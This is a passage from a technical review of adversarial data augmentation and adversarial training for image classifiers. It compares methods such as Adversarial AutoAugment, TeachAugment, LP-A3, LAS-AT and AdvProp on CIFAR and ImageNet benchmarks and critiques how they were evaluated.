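| Adversarial AutoAugment | 3.6 | 19.4 |
| PointAugment | 2.9 | 17.5 |
| TeachAugment | 2.5 | 16.8 |

Maximising the loss gave worse results than using no adversary, and the altered images had visibly lost their content. PointAugment, a method first developed for 3D point clouds, did better by limiting how far the loss on an altered image can exceed the loss on the original.

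This did not test Adversarial AutoAugment as Zhang and colleagues ran it, because Suzuki's adversary could change colours much more freely and learned from gradients instead of REINFORCE. The original policy network may have avoided this failure partly because it learned so little.

### Four kinds of restraint

In the formulas below, $L$ is the target network's loss, $\tau$ is an alteration and $x$ is the original image.

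| Restraint | What the adversary maximises |
|---|---|
| Limit on magnitude | $L(\tau(x))$, subject to $m(\tau) \le m_{\max}$ |
| Entropy or diversity term | $\sum_j p_j L_j + \lambda H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of its choices |
| Distance penalty | $L(\tau(x)) - \beta\, d(x, \tau(x))$ |
| Second model | $L_{\text{target}}(\tau(x)) - L_{\text{teacher}}(\tau(x))$ |

**Limits on magnitude** are the simplest safeguard. Zhang and colleagues allow rotations of at most 30 degrees, so a 6 can't become a 9. The limits protect labels less well for SamplePairing, which blends in a second image but, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey, keeps only the first image's label. The second image's weight is at most 0.4, so the labelled image dominates, but the label is still partly wrong. SamplePairing was also one of the operations that the adversary came to use more often.

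The right limit also depends on the data. For house numbers, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) removes rotation. It also removes horizontal shifts, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the picture can look like a 3. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) describes a model trained on digits whose rotation varied by class. A single learned rotation range was too wide for some classes, which made confusion between 6s and 9s more likely.

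Even moderate limits can allow the adversary to erase an image's content. Suzuki's colour network multiplies each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, then adds or subtracts up to about 0.4. Both numbers can depend on the pixel's colour. The network could therefore multiply every value by 0.6, then add 0.4 to black, subtract 0.2 from white and shift the colours in between by intermediate amounts, which would turn every pixel the same grey, with a value of 0.4.

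Entropy terms stop the adversary from always using the same operation, but they don't depend on whether the label still fits the image. Suppose one of 16 operations erases the image, for a loss of 2.3, and the others all produce a loss of 0.5. With an entropy weight of $\lambda = 1$, the best adversary picks the erasing operation 29% of the time. Even a very large weight only lowers this to 6%, the rate of random choice.

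TeachAugment instead gets variety by storing earlier versions of the augmentation networks and training the classifier with a randomly chosen one, favouring recent versions. Without this, the error rose from 2.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.8% to 17.3% on CIFAR-100. AROID, a method for adversarial training, has separate terms for diversity and for affinity to the original data.

**Distance penalties** depend on a good measure of distance. Darkening a whole photograph changes every pixel but leaves the label correct, while erasing one small object changes few pixels and makes the label wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding a distance that avoids this problem is as hard as the classification task itself. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together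 than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Imperfect distances can still be useful. Dang and colleagues combined perceptual and pixel penalties in their guided search, and Suzuki's TeachAugment penalises changes in the overall distribution of colours. Removing this colour penalty raised TeachAugment's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.5% to 3.0% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 16.8% to 16.5%. Suzuki attributes this to CIFAR-10's narrower range of colours, which altered images more easily fall outside.

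### A distance penalty in a garlic field

*Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* applies a distance penalty to seedling detection. A tracked vehicle photographs rows of garlic from above, and a detector locates the seedlings so that farmers can find and replant the gaps. Glare and shadow make the seedlings harder to detect. The dataset has 561 field photographs with 55,516 marked seedlings, which the researchers cut into 2,234 smaller images. Their main test used the brightest 10% and the darkest 10% of images.

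The policy network takes each image as input and chooses a lighting change, a texture change such as blur, a way of removing detail such as pixelation, and the region to alter. The region can be the whole image or only its over-exposed, under-exposed or normally exposed parts.

Training alternates between the two networks. The detector takes six steps on original and altered images while the policy network stays fixed. Then the detector stays fixed while the policy network samples ten alterations for each image in a batch, and REINFORCE makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for turning image $x$ into $x'$ is

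$$R = L_{\text{det}}(x') - \beta\,\big(1 - \text{SSIM}(x, x')\big)$$

$L_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. With $\beta = 10$, an alteration that lowers SSIM from 1 to 0.8 improves the adversary's objective only if it raises the detector's loss by more than 2.

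The full method reached an AP50 of 91.6%, which is 0.9 points above the baseline. AP50 is average precision, a summary of how many seedlings the detector finds and how many of its detections are real. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. The researchers also varied the reward:

| Reward for the policy network | AP50 (%) |
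|---|---|
| No policy network (baseline) | 90.7 |
| Random reward | 90.9 |
| Detection loss only | 91.0 |
| Detection loss with a pixel-by-pixel penalty, $\beta = 10$ | 91.1 |
| Detection loss with the SSIM penalty, $\beta = 5$ | 91.3 |
| Detection loss with the SSIM penalty, $\beta = 10$ | 91.6 |
| Detection loss with the SSIM penalty, $\beta = 15$ or $20$ | 91.5 |

Rewarding high loss alone was only 0.1 points better than a random reward. The study reports no repeated runs, so this could easily be chance. The 0.6-point gain from the SSIM penalty is more convincing, because all four settings beat the version without it. The comparison with the pixel penalty is weaker, because the two penalties are on different scales and the same $\beta$ doesn't make them equally strict.

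The baseline used no augmentation, so the 0.9-point gain doesn't show that the method beats well-tuned random augmentation. The gain was smaller on a test set balanced between dark, medium and bright images (0.6 points) and with a newer detector (0.4 points). In the main test, precision in detecting missing seedlings rose from 70.2% to 75.0%, a more useful improvement for a farmer, but on the balanced set it rose only from 74.7% to 75.1%. Training took about four times as long, but the detector needed no extra computation in use.

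The policy also may not have depended much on the image. It chose the whole image 96.5% of the time, pixelation 89.2%, a brightness change 87.5% and motion blur 75.6%. A single policy for all images could have made much the same choices.

### TeachAugment: a teacher that must still recognise the image

A second network can judge whether an altered image is still recognisable. In TeachAugment, the adversary raises the target network's loss while keeping the loss of this second network, the teacher, low:

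$$\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f_\theta(a_\phi(x))\big) - L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(a_\phi(x))\big)\Big]$$

Here $a_\phi$ is the augmentation, $f_\theta$ is the target network and $f_{\hat\theta}$ is the teacher. On a plain grey image, both networks have a loss of about 2.3, so the adversary scores about zero. It also scores about zero on an upside-down 6 that both networks classify as a 9. But if a tilted car gives the target network a loss of 1.5 and the teacher a loss of 0.6, the adversary scores 0.9.

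The teacher is a moving average of the target network. After each step, its weights become $\hat\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\hat\theta + 0.001\,\theta$, which averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, or two and a half epochs on CIFAR. Suzuki also tried teachers trained in advance. With the smaller Wide-ResNet-40-2 as the target on CIFAR-100, the error was 20.3% with the moving average, 21.3% with a pretrained copy of the same network, and 21.6% with a pretrained larger network. Suzuki suspects that the adversary overfits to a teacher that never changes. The drawback of a moving average is that it soon picks up the target's mistakes, such as classifying upside-down 6s as "6".

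With ordinary cross-entropy, this objective gave an error of 18.7% on CIFAR-100, slightly worse than the 18.4% without an adversary. When the target network is very confident, small changes to the image barely affect its loss, so the adversary gets almost no gradient. To fix this, Suzuki replaced the first term with $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, and the error fell to 17.4%. But the two terms then no longer cancel on a ruined image, so the adversary is less restrained than under the original formula.

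The remaining improvement to 16.8% came from the stored augmentation networks and slightly softened labels in the adversary's loss. The colour penalty did harm on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, the error without any of these three additions was 3.0%, barely below the 3.1% baseline. The teacher does seem to help through the augmentation, though. When Suzuki dropped the adversary and trained the target network to agree with the teacher, errors stayed close to the baseline on both datasets.

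TeachAugment's results are respectable but not clearly better than those of other methods. Its error with ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 22.2%, compared with 22.4% for AutoAugment, but its error with PyramidNet on CIFAR-100 was higher than AutoAugment's, at 11.8% compared with 10.7%. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

*Adversarial AutoMixup* (Qin, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of teacher for an adversary that blends several images and their labels. It adds a term that uses the teacher to measure how similar the blend looks to its source images.

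### LP-A3: as different as possible with the same label

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation*, reverse the roles of loss and distance. Their method, LP-A3, looks for the altered image $x'$ that differs most from the original while the classifier remains almost as sure of the correct label $y$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log F(x')[y] \ge \log F(x)[y] - \sigma$$

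$F(x)[y]$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, and $\phi(x)$ contains the activations from its layers. The idea, which comes from information theory, is that an ideal altered image keeps nothing from the original except what determines the label. LP-A3 adds a little noise to the original and then takes five gradient steps on the pixels, with a growing penalty for breaking the constraint. The classifier then trains on both the original and the altered image.

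LP-A3 needs no second network, because the classifier being trained also checks the examples. The constraint is very tight. Yang and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100, and at 0.02 the correct label's probability may fall from 0.90 only to 0.88. An image that meets the constraint at 0.02 raises the loss by at most 0.02, so LP-A3's examples are hard only in that they are far from the original. The constraint also preserves labels only for images that the classifier already recognises. If an untrained classifier gives each of ten labels a probability of 10% for every image, a plain grey image meets the constraint.

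The gains were largest where correct labels were scarce. In the table, FixMatch trains a model on a few labelled images and on the model's own confident predictions for the rest, and PES is a method for training on data with many wrong labels.

| Training data and method | Accuracy without LP-A3 (%) | Accuracy with LP-A3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 labels, FixMatch | 89.51 | 92.39 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 labels, FixMatch | 49.30 | 56.16 |
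| CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels, FixMatch | 74.31 | 77.11 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% noisy labels, PES | 74.19 | 74.57 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% noisy labels, PES | 21.15 | 40.61 |
| CIFAR-10, all labels, Adversarial AutoAugment | 97.09 | 97.20 |

The jump at 90% noise is surprising because *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) finds, through theoretical analysis, that augmentation amplifies the uncertainty from wrong labels and makes models generalise worse. One likely reason for the jump is that LP-A3 preserved the labels that PES had guessed, not the noisy ones in the dataset.

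The last row is also a rare independent run of Adversarial AutoAugment. It reached 97.09% after 150 epochs, about one percentage point below the 98.10% that Zhang and colleagues published for 200 epochs. Yang and colleagues don't give the number of copies per image, so the two figures may not be comparable.

The best evidence for label preservation comes from medical images. On eight datasets with two networks each, RandAugment lowered accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons, while LP-A3 raised it in all 16, by 0.08 to 1.6 points. In examples of skin images, RandAugment had changed the colour of the relevant area or covered it. However, RandAugment ran at one setting throughout, and a weaker one might have reduced accuracy less.

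Yang and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy on the altered images to check that the labels were still correct. This is a weak check, because LP-A3 chooses those images to keep the same classifier confident. Asking people to label the images would be more convincing.

### How tight should the limit be?

If the limit on the adversary is very tight, it has little to choose from and the method becomes ordinary mild augmentation. A very loose limit trains the classifier to ignore differences that matter. Tramèr and colleagues showed this second problem with handwritten digits. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and networks trained to resist small changes still classified it as a 3. One network came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) would alter its correct answer. The guarantee held,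 but that limit allowed changes to the digit itself, and on images that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand within it, the network's labels matched those of human labellers only 12% of the time.

Changing the label along with the image avoids part of this dilemma. When Lee and colleagues gave each rotation of a digit its own label, the error on rotated 6s and 9s fell from 13% to 1.1%. A milder version trains the classifier to be less confident on heavily altered images, but *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that this helps less when several augmentations are combined.

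In practice, researchers choose the limit by trial and error, and often apparently on the test data:

- Zhang and colleagues took their magnitude ranges from AutoAugment, but they chose the number of policies by test accuracy.
- Suzuki chose how much to soften the labels on CIFAR by the lowest error in the reported experiments, then used that value in the comparison with other methods.
- Yang and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ and the share of images to alter according to the results they report, where accuracy peaked at a middle value of $\sigma$.
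- The garlic researchers picked $\beta = 10$ from results on their main test split, although they had 224 validation images and used them to set learning rates.

This makes small gains look larger than they are. If five settings are equally good and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of the five will score about 0.23 points above their average by luck alone. That is twice LP-A3's gain over Adversarial AutoAugment, but well below the 0.6-point gain from the garlic study's SSIM penalty.

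## How does it differ from adversarial training against attacks?

Adversarial AutoAugment trains a network on visibly altered images to improve its accuracy on ordinary ones, while adversarial training uses nearly invisible changes to make a network withstand an attacker. Strong augmentation alone gives almost no protection against pixel attacks, and adversarial training gives almost none against rotations. The distinction isn't absolute, because an attacker can also use rotations, and training on pixel attacks can improve accuracy on ordinary images if the network handles the attacked images separately.

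### The two methods side by side

| | Adversarial AutoAugment | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | the type and strength of ten image operations | every pixel value |
| What each choice applies to | the whole training set, for one epoch | one image, for one training step |
| How it finds hard changes | REINFORCE, from one loss per policy | the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels |
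| Size of the change | plainly visible, such as a 30-degree rotation | usually invisible, at most 8/255 per pixel value |
| What researchers measure | clean test error | clean accuracy and accuracy under attack |

The adversary in Adversarial AutoAugment also produces far fewer outputs. A 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 uses 1,600 policies, while adversarial training of the same length computes 10 million perturbations, one for each of the 50,000 images in every epoch.

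Zhang and colleagues repeatedly write that harder examples make the target network learn "more robust features", but they report only clean test error and test no attacks. By "robust" they seem to mean features that work better on new, unaltered images, which is a reasonable use of the word but a different claim from resistance to attacks. Nobody else seems to have tested the method against attacks either, which is hard to do without public code or policies.

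### Does strong augmentation protect against pixel attacks?

Networks trained with similar augmentations give a fairly clear answer. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, attacked several of them with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, converted from their error rates:

| Augmentation | Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | Images under PGD attack |
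|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 73.6 | 8.7 |
| Cutout | 74.1 | 4.0 |
| Mixup (blends two images and their labels) | 79.0 | 6.7 |
| AutoAugment | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| AugMix (blends altered versions of one image) | 87.6 | 13.2 |
| PixMix (blends in fractals and similar pictures) | 90.5 | 17.9 |

AutoAugment, whose operations Adversarial AutoAugment borrows, helped the network with corrupted images but made it slightly worse under attack. PixMix did best on both, though 18% accuracy under such a weak attack is still not much of a defence. On ImageNet, the same attack budget reduced the accuracy of every method tested to zero. These figures come from PGD alone, so the networks might well do even worse under AutoAttack.

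More recent measurements show the same pattern. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, compared training with and without RandAugment. On CIFAR-10, RandAugment lowered the error on corrupted images from 30.5% to 19.7%. Under an $\ell_2$ attack the error fell only from 77.7% to 76.3%, and under an $\ell_\infty$ attack it rose from 98.5% to 99.9%.

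Yoo and Yoon argue that augmentation improves every kind of robustness when some of the altered images lie very close to the originals. Their proof concerns how little the loss changes near the trained weights. Their results on corrupted images mostly fit the claim, but their results on $\ell_\infty$ attacks fit it poorly. On CIFAR-10, error under these attacks rose slightly with all five augmentation methods they tried, including those that produce many nearby images.

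Gains in clean accuracy don't predict robustness either. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of augmented images from none to all. Mixup lowered clean error but gave the highest error under PGD. Images from a GAN barely changed clean error but gave the lowest error under attack. Accuracy and robustness can still go together, since ordinary flips, crops, rotations and colour changes gave the lowest clean error and were also among the most robust.

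The protection is weak partly because the direction of a change matters more than its size. Brightening a mid-grey image by 10% moves every pixel value by about 13 steps out of 255, which is more than an attacker with a budget of 8/255 may use, yet most classifiers still label the image correctly. PGD can raise some of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and lower others, in whichever combination increases the network's loss most. An augmentation policy has only a few settings per image, so it can produce very few of those combinations.

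### Rotations and shifts as attacks

An attacker may also rotate or shift an image. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image's width and height. They tested every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 versions of each image, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. Adversarial AutoAugment has the same limit on rotations but allows much larger shifts.

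| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images (%) | One random change (%) | Worst of 775 changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$) | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of 10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet | Random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
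| ImageNet | Worst of 10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

Adversarial training on pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On handwritten digits, it reduced accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift from 26.0% to 1.2%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

Pixel attacks rely mainly on gradients, but gradients are poor at finding the rotations and shifts that fool a network. Against the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps on the angle and shift reduced accuracy only to 62.7%, while trying ten random changes reduced it to 20.1%. The loss rises and falls many times as an image turns, so a gradient attack gets stuck on a low peak. So for geometric operations, the policy network in Adversarial AutoAugment may lose little by working without gradients.

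The "worst of 10" defence is a form of augmentation and a form of adversarial training at once. For each training image:

1. The program draws ten random rotations and shifts.
2. The network computes its loss on each of the ten versions.
3. The network trains only on the version with the highest loss.

This approximates the per-example minimax objective using random sampling instead of PGD. MaxUp later applied the same selection rule to other augmentations. Training takes about six times as long as usual because each image needs ten loss calculations instead of one, though still only one weight update.

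Ten tries are often enough because many changes fool the network. If 20% of the allowed changes cause a mistake on some image, ten random draws include at least one such change with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If only 5% do, the probability is 40%. The defence therefore gets weaker as the network improves and its remaining mistakes become rarer.

On CIFAR-10, training with random rotations and shifts provided most of the protection, raising accuracy under attack from 2.8% to 58.9%. Training on the worst of ten random changes added another ten points. On ImageNet, random changes improved accuracy under attack by only 1.5 points over the standard network, while worst-of-10 training improved it by 21. Worst-of-10 training also kept clean accuracy at 76.1%, whereas random changes lowered it to 66.0%. This gap is surprisingly large, since both methods transform every training image, and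 it would be good to see the result replicated.

Engstrom and colleagues improved these results further by having the network classify several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image and taking the most common answer. Together with worst-of-10 training, this raised accuracy under the worst rotation and shift to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The follow-up *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) added a regularisation term to encourage consistent predictions under the worst transformations. Ordinary networks trained this way beat networks designed specifically to handle rotations.

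A network trained with Adversarial AutoAugment would probably resist spatial attacks on CIFAR-10 much better than a standard one, since even random rotations and shifts help a lot on that dataset. The same evidence gives less reason to expect this on ImageNet, because the policy network doesn't pick the worst change for each image.

### LAS-AT: a policy network that chooses attacks

In research on attacks, the method most similar to Adversarial AutoAugment is LAS-AT, by Jia and colleagues. It also trains a target network against a second network updated with REINFORCE, but the second network chooses the settings of a PGD attack. Ordinary adversarial training keeps these settings fixed, typically at a perturbation budget of 8, a step size of 2 and ten steps, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

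The strategy network is a ResNet-18 that takes an image and outputs probabilities for three settings:

- a perturbation budget from 3 to 15
- a step size from 1 to 6
- a number of steps from 3 to 15

If all of these are whole numbers, there are 13 × 6 × 13 = 1,014 possible strategies, compared with $10^{22}$ policies in Adversarial AutoAugment. The settings also interact. For example, three steps of size 1 can't move a pixel value more than 3 from its starting point, even with a budget of 15.

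The program samples an attack strategy for each image, uses it to run PGD against the target network, and trains the target network on the resulting adversarial image. The number of PGD steps is a discrete choice, so the strategy network needs REINFORCE for the same reason as the policy network in Adversarial AutoAugment.

Their rewards differ more. Zhang and colleagues reward only high loss, while Jia and colleagues also reward attacks that are good for the target network to train on. To find out, the program makes a trial copy of the target network and trains it for one step on the attacked image. If $w$ denotes the current weights, $\hat w$ the weights after that step, and $x_a$ the image attacked with strategy $a$, the reward is

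$$R(a) = \underbrace{L(f_w(x_a), y)}_{\mathcal{L}_1} \; \underbrace{-\,\alpha\, L(f_{\hat w}(x_{\text{ref}}), y)}_{\alpha \mathcal{L}_2} \; \underbrace{-\,\beta\, L(f_{\hat w}(x), y)}_{\beta \mathcal{L}_3}$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_1$, is the adversarial part and is large when the attack succeeds. $\mathcal{L}_2$ is large when the updated network resists a standard reference attack, which produces the image $x_{\text{ref}}$. $\mathcal{L}_3$ is large when the updated network does well on the unaltered image $x$. The weights are $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$.

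Suppose a strong attack produces a loss of 2.0, and afterwards the network has a loss of 1.5 on the reference attack and 0.6 on the clean image. The reward is 2.0 − 3.0 − 2.4 = −3.4. A milder attack with losses of 1.6, 1.4 and 0.5 gets 1.6 − 2.8 − 2.0 = −3.2, so the strategy network learns to choose it even though it is less damaging. These numbers exaggerate the effect, because a single training step changes the later losses very little. A budget of 15 produces a much higher $\mathcal{L}_1$ than a budget of 3, so $\mathcal{L}_1$ probably dominates in practice.

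LAS-AT improved every adversarial training method that Jia and colleagues combined it with. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255. They used Wide-ResNet-34-10 for the CIFAR datasets and a smaller network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. TRADES and AWP are two stronger variants of adversarial training.

| Dataset | Base method | Clean, without LAS-AT | Clean, with LAS-AT | AutoAttack, without LAS-AT | AutoAttack, with LAS-AT |
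|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 85.17 | 86.23 | 51.69 | 53.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.72 | 85.24 | 53.40 | 54.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 85.57 | 87.74 | 53.90 | 55.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training | 60.89 | 61.80 | 27.86 | 29.03 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD training | 43.98 | 44.86 | 13.78 | 16.74 |

The gain of 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 is respectable for this field, and it is more convincing because it comes from AutoAttack. In an ablation with the smaller ResNet-18, the reward terms contributed as follows:

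| Reward | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_1$ only | 81.83 | 53.88 | 49.06 |
| $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ | 81.54 | 53.98 | 49.34 |
| $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_3$ | 81.90 | 53.89 | 49.20 |
| All three | 82.30 | 54.29 | 49.89 |

The two helpful terms together added 0.83 points under AutoAttack, but each alone added less than 0.3, which could be due to chance. Ordinary adversarial training of the same network reached 82.56% on clean images and 53.15% under ten-step PGD. Compared with this baseline, the purely adversarial reward gained 0.7 points against PGD and lost 0.7 on clean images, and the other two terms recovered most of the lost clean accuracy.

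As in Adversarial AutoAugment, the chosen changes grew stronger during training. The budgets were spread over the whole range at first, but a few large ones dominated by the end. This shift was more pronounced than in Adversarial AutoAugment. The strategy network has far fewer options to learn, and it gets a reward for every image in a batch, while Adversarial AutoAugment's policy network gets only eight rewards per epoch.

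The shift also complicates the comparison, because the base methods never train on budgets above 8, while LAS-AT trains on budgets up to 15. Jia and colleagues compared LAS-AT with random search and two automatic searches over the same ranges, and LAS-AT performed better than all three. But random search normally looks for one good setting, so this comparison doesn't show how well a new random strategy for each image would do. Testing that would be an important control, given how well random policies did compared with Adversarial AutoAugment.

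LAS-AT was also more robust than three hand-designed schedules that move from weak attacks to strong ones. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 55.6%, compared with 49.9% for the best of the three, friendly adversarial training. But friendly adversarial training had higher clean accuracy (88.0% compared with 85.0%), so part of the gap reflects a different tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy.

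### Why adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy

In the rotation experiments, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the standard one. This drop in accuracy depends heavily on the attack budget, the maximum size of the perturbation. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists ResNet-50 networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, with accuracies of 75.8% for a budget of zero, 75.6% for 0.05 and 56.1% for 5.

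Some methods let the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an adjustable trade-off parameter. Raising this parameter lowered clean accuracy and increased robust accuracy for both sizes.

The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy persists in current work. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods, and most of those below the standard network's 76.2% accuracy were adversarially trained. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes the aim of current research as the best possible robustness with the smallest possible drop in clean accuracy. A new defence in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) improves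 robustness but modestly reduces clean accuracy.

One explanation for the drop in clean accuracy is that some useful features are too faint to survive an attack. Suppose a faint texture, which changes pixel values by only 2/255, identifies the correct class in 95% of images, and the object's outline does so in 85%. A network that relies on the texture classifies 95% of clean images correctly, but an attacker who can change pixel values by up to 8/255 can reverse the texture in any image and reduce accuracy to zero. A network that relies on the outline is 85% accurate with or without the attack. Adversarial training pushes the network towards the outline, so clean accuracy drops by ten percentage points.

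Augmentation does less to discourage the network from using such features. A rotated image still contains the texture, so the network can keep using it, although operations that remove fine detail may weaken the texture. The extra variety also makes individual training images harder to memorise. Adversarial AutoAugment tries to reduce memorisation further by making the images harder to classify, but this works only within limits, as Suzuki's experiment with an unrestrained adversary showed.

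### AdvProp: pixel attacks that raise clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, proposed a different explanation, that attacked and clean images follow different distributions and a network trained on one does worse on the other. When they trained an EfficientNet-B3 only on attacked ImageNet images, it reached 78.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. Finishing the training on clean images recovered all but 0.2 points. With the same schedule, the much larger EfficientNet-B7 ended up 0.3 points above ordinary training.

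This shows that the damage to clean accuracy is mostly reversible. It doesn't rule out the faint-features explanation, because the network may go back to using those features in the final phase and lose its robustness. Xie and colleagues were interested in clean accuracy and did not test for that loss.

Their method, AdvProp, trains on clean and attacked images together and changes how the network normalises them. Most image classifiers use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch's average from each feature and divides by its standard deviation. If a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, a mixed batch has an average of 1, which is wrong for both. AdvProp therefore keeps a second set of normalisation layers for attacked images, while all other layers are shared:

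1. PGD attacks the batch, using the second set.
2. The network computes its loss on the clean images with the main set and on the attacked images with the second set.
3. The network takes one training step to lower the sum of the two losses.

After training, the second set can be thrown away. The attacks are weak, with budgets of 1 to 4 out of 255 in the main experiments.

AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%, and the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5%, the best ImageNet result without extra data at the time. Separate normalisation mattered most for older networks. For ResNet-50, mixing clean and attacked images without separate normalisation lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. For EfficientNet-B7, simple mixing gave 85.1%, so separate normalisation added only 0.1 points.

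Xie and colleagues also compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, starting from basic crops and flips. These are the gains in percentage points on ImageNet:

| Network | AutoAugment | AdvProp | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (smallest) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 (largest) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

On the larger networks, the gains from pixel attacks and visible transformations partly add up, which suggests that the networks learn somewhat different things from each. Small networks did better with weaker attacks. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.6% accuracy with an attack budget of 1 and 77.1% with a budget of 4. Xie and colleagues picked the best budget for each network using the same images they tested on, so the main gains they report are probably a little too high.

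AdvProp also benefits from normalising augmented images separately. Adding a third set of normalisation layers for images altered by AutoAugment raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9%. Visible transformations apparently shift the distribution too, though less harmfully than attacks do. Adversarial AutoAugment passes all its images through the same normalisation layers, and its stronger policies might gain from separate ones.

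For ResNet-50, Adversarial AutoAugment's improvement of 3.1 points is much larger than AdvProp's 0.4, but at most about a third of that gain came from the adversary. Both methods require a lot of computation. With five attack steps, AdvProp needs roughly seven times as much as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) greatly reduces the computation needed for the attacks and is meant to keep the benefits. Simply shortening AdvProp to 15 epochs saves as much computation, but accuracy dropped sharply to 66.8%.

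## Can a learned augmentation policy make adversarial training work better?

A learned augmentation policy can improve adversarial training, at least on standard benchmarks. AROID, a method that trains a policy network alongside an adversarially trained classifier, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.3% to 55.9% and also improved clean accuracy. But a well-tuned random policy achieves most of that gain, and the adversarial part of AROID's reward contributes fairly little. The benefit almost disappears when the training data includes tens of millions of generated images.

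### Robust overfitting

An adversarially trained network often gets worse at resisting attacks on test images while its training loss is still falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training. When they continued training some public ImageNet models, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Ordinary training rarely causes such a decline. A common explanation is that the training set is too small, so the network memorises how to resist attacks on those images.

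The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from its best epoch. Rice and colleagues chose that epoch using 1,000 images held out from training, and a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they chose the epoch on the test set. Early stopping also brought plain PGD training to 57.7% on a larger network, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES. Part of the progress attributed to newer methods evidently came from early stopping.

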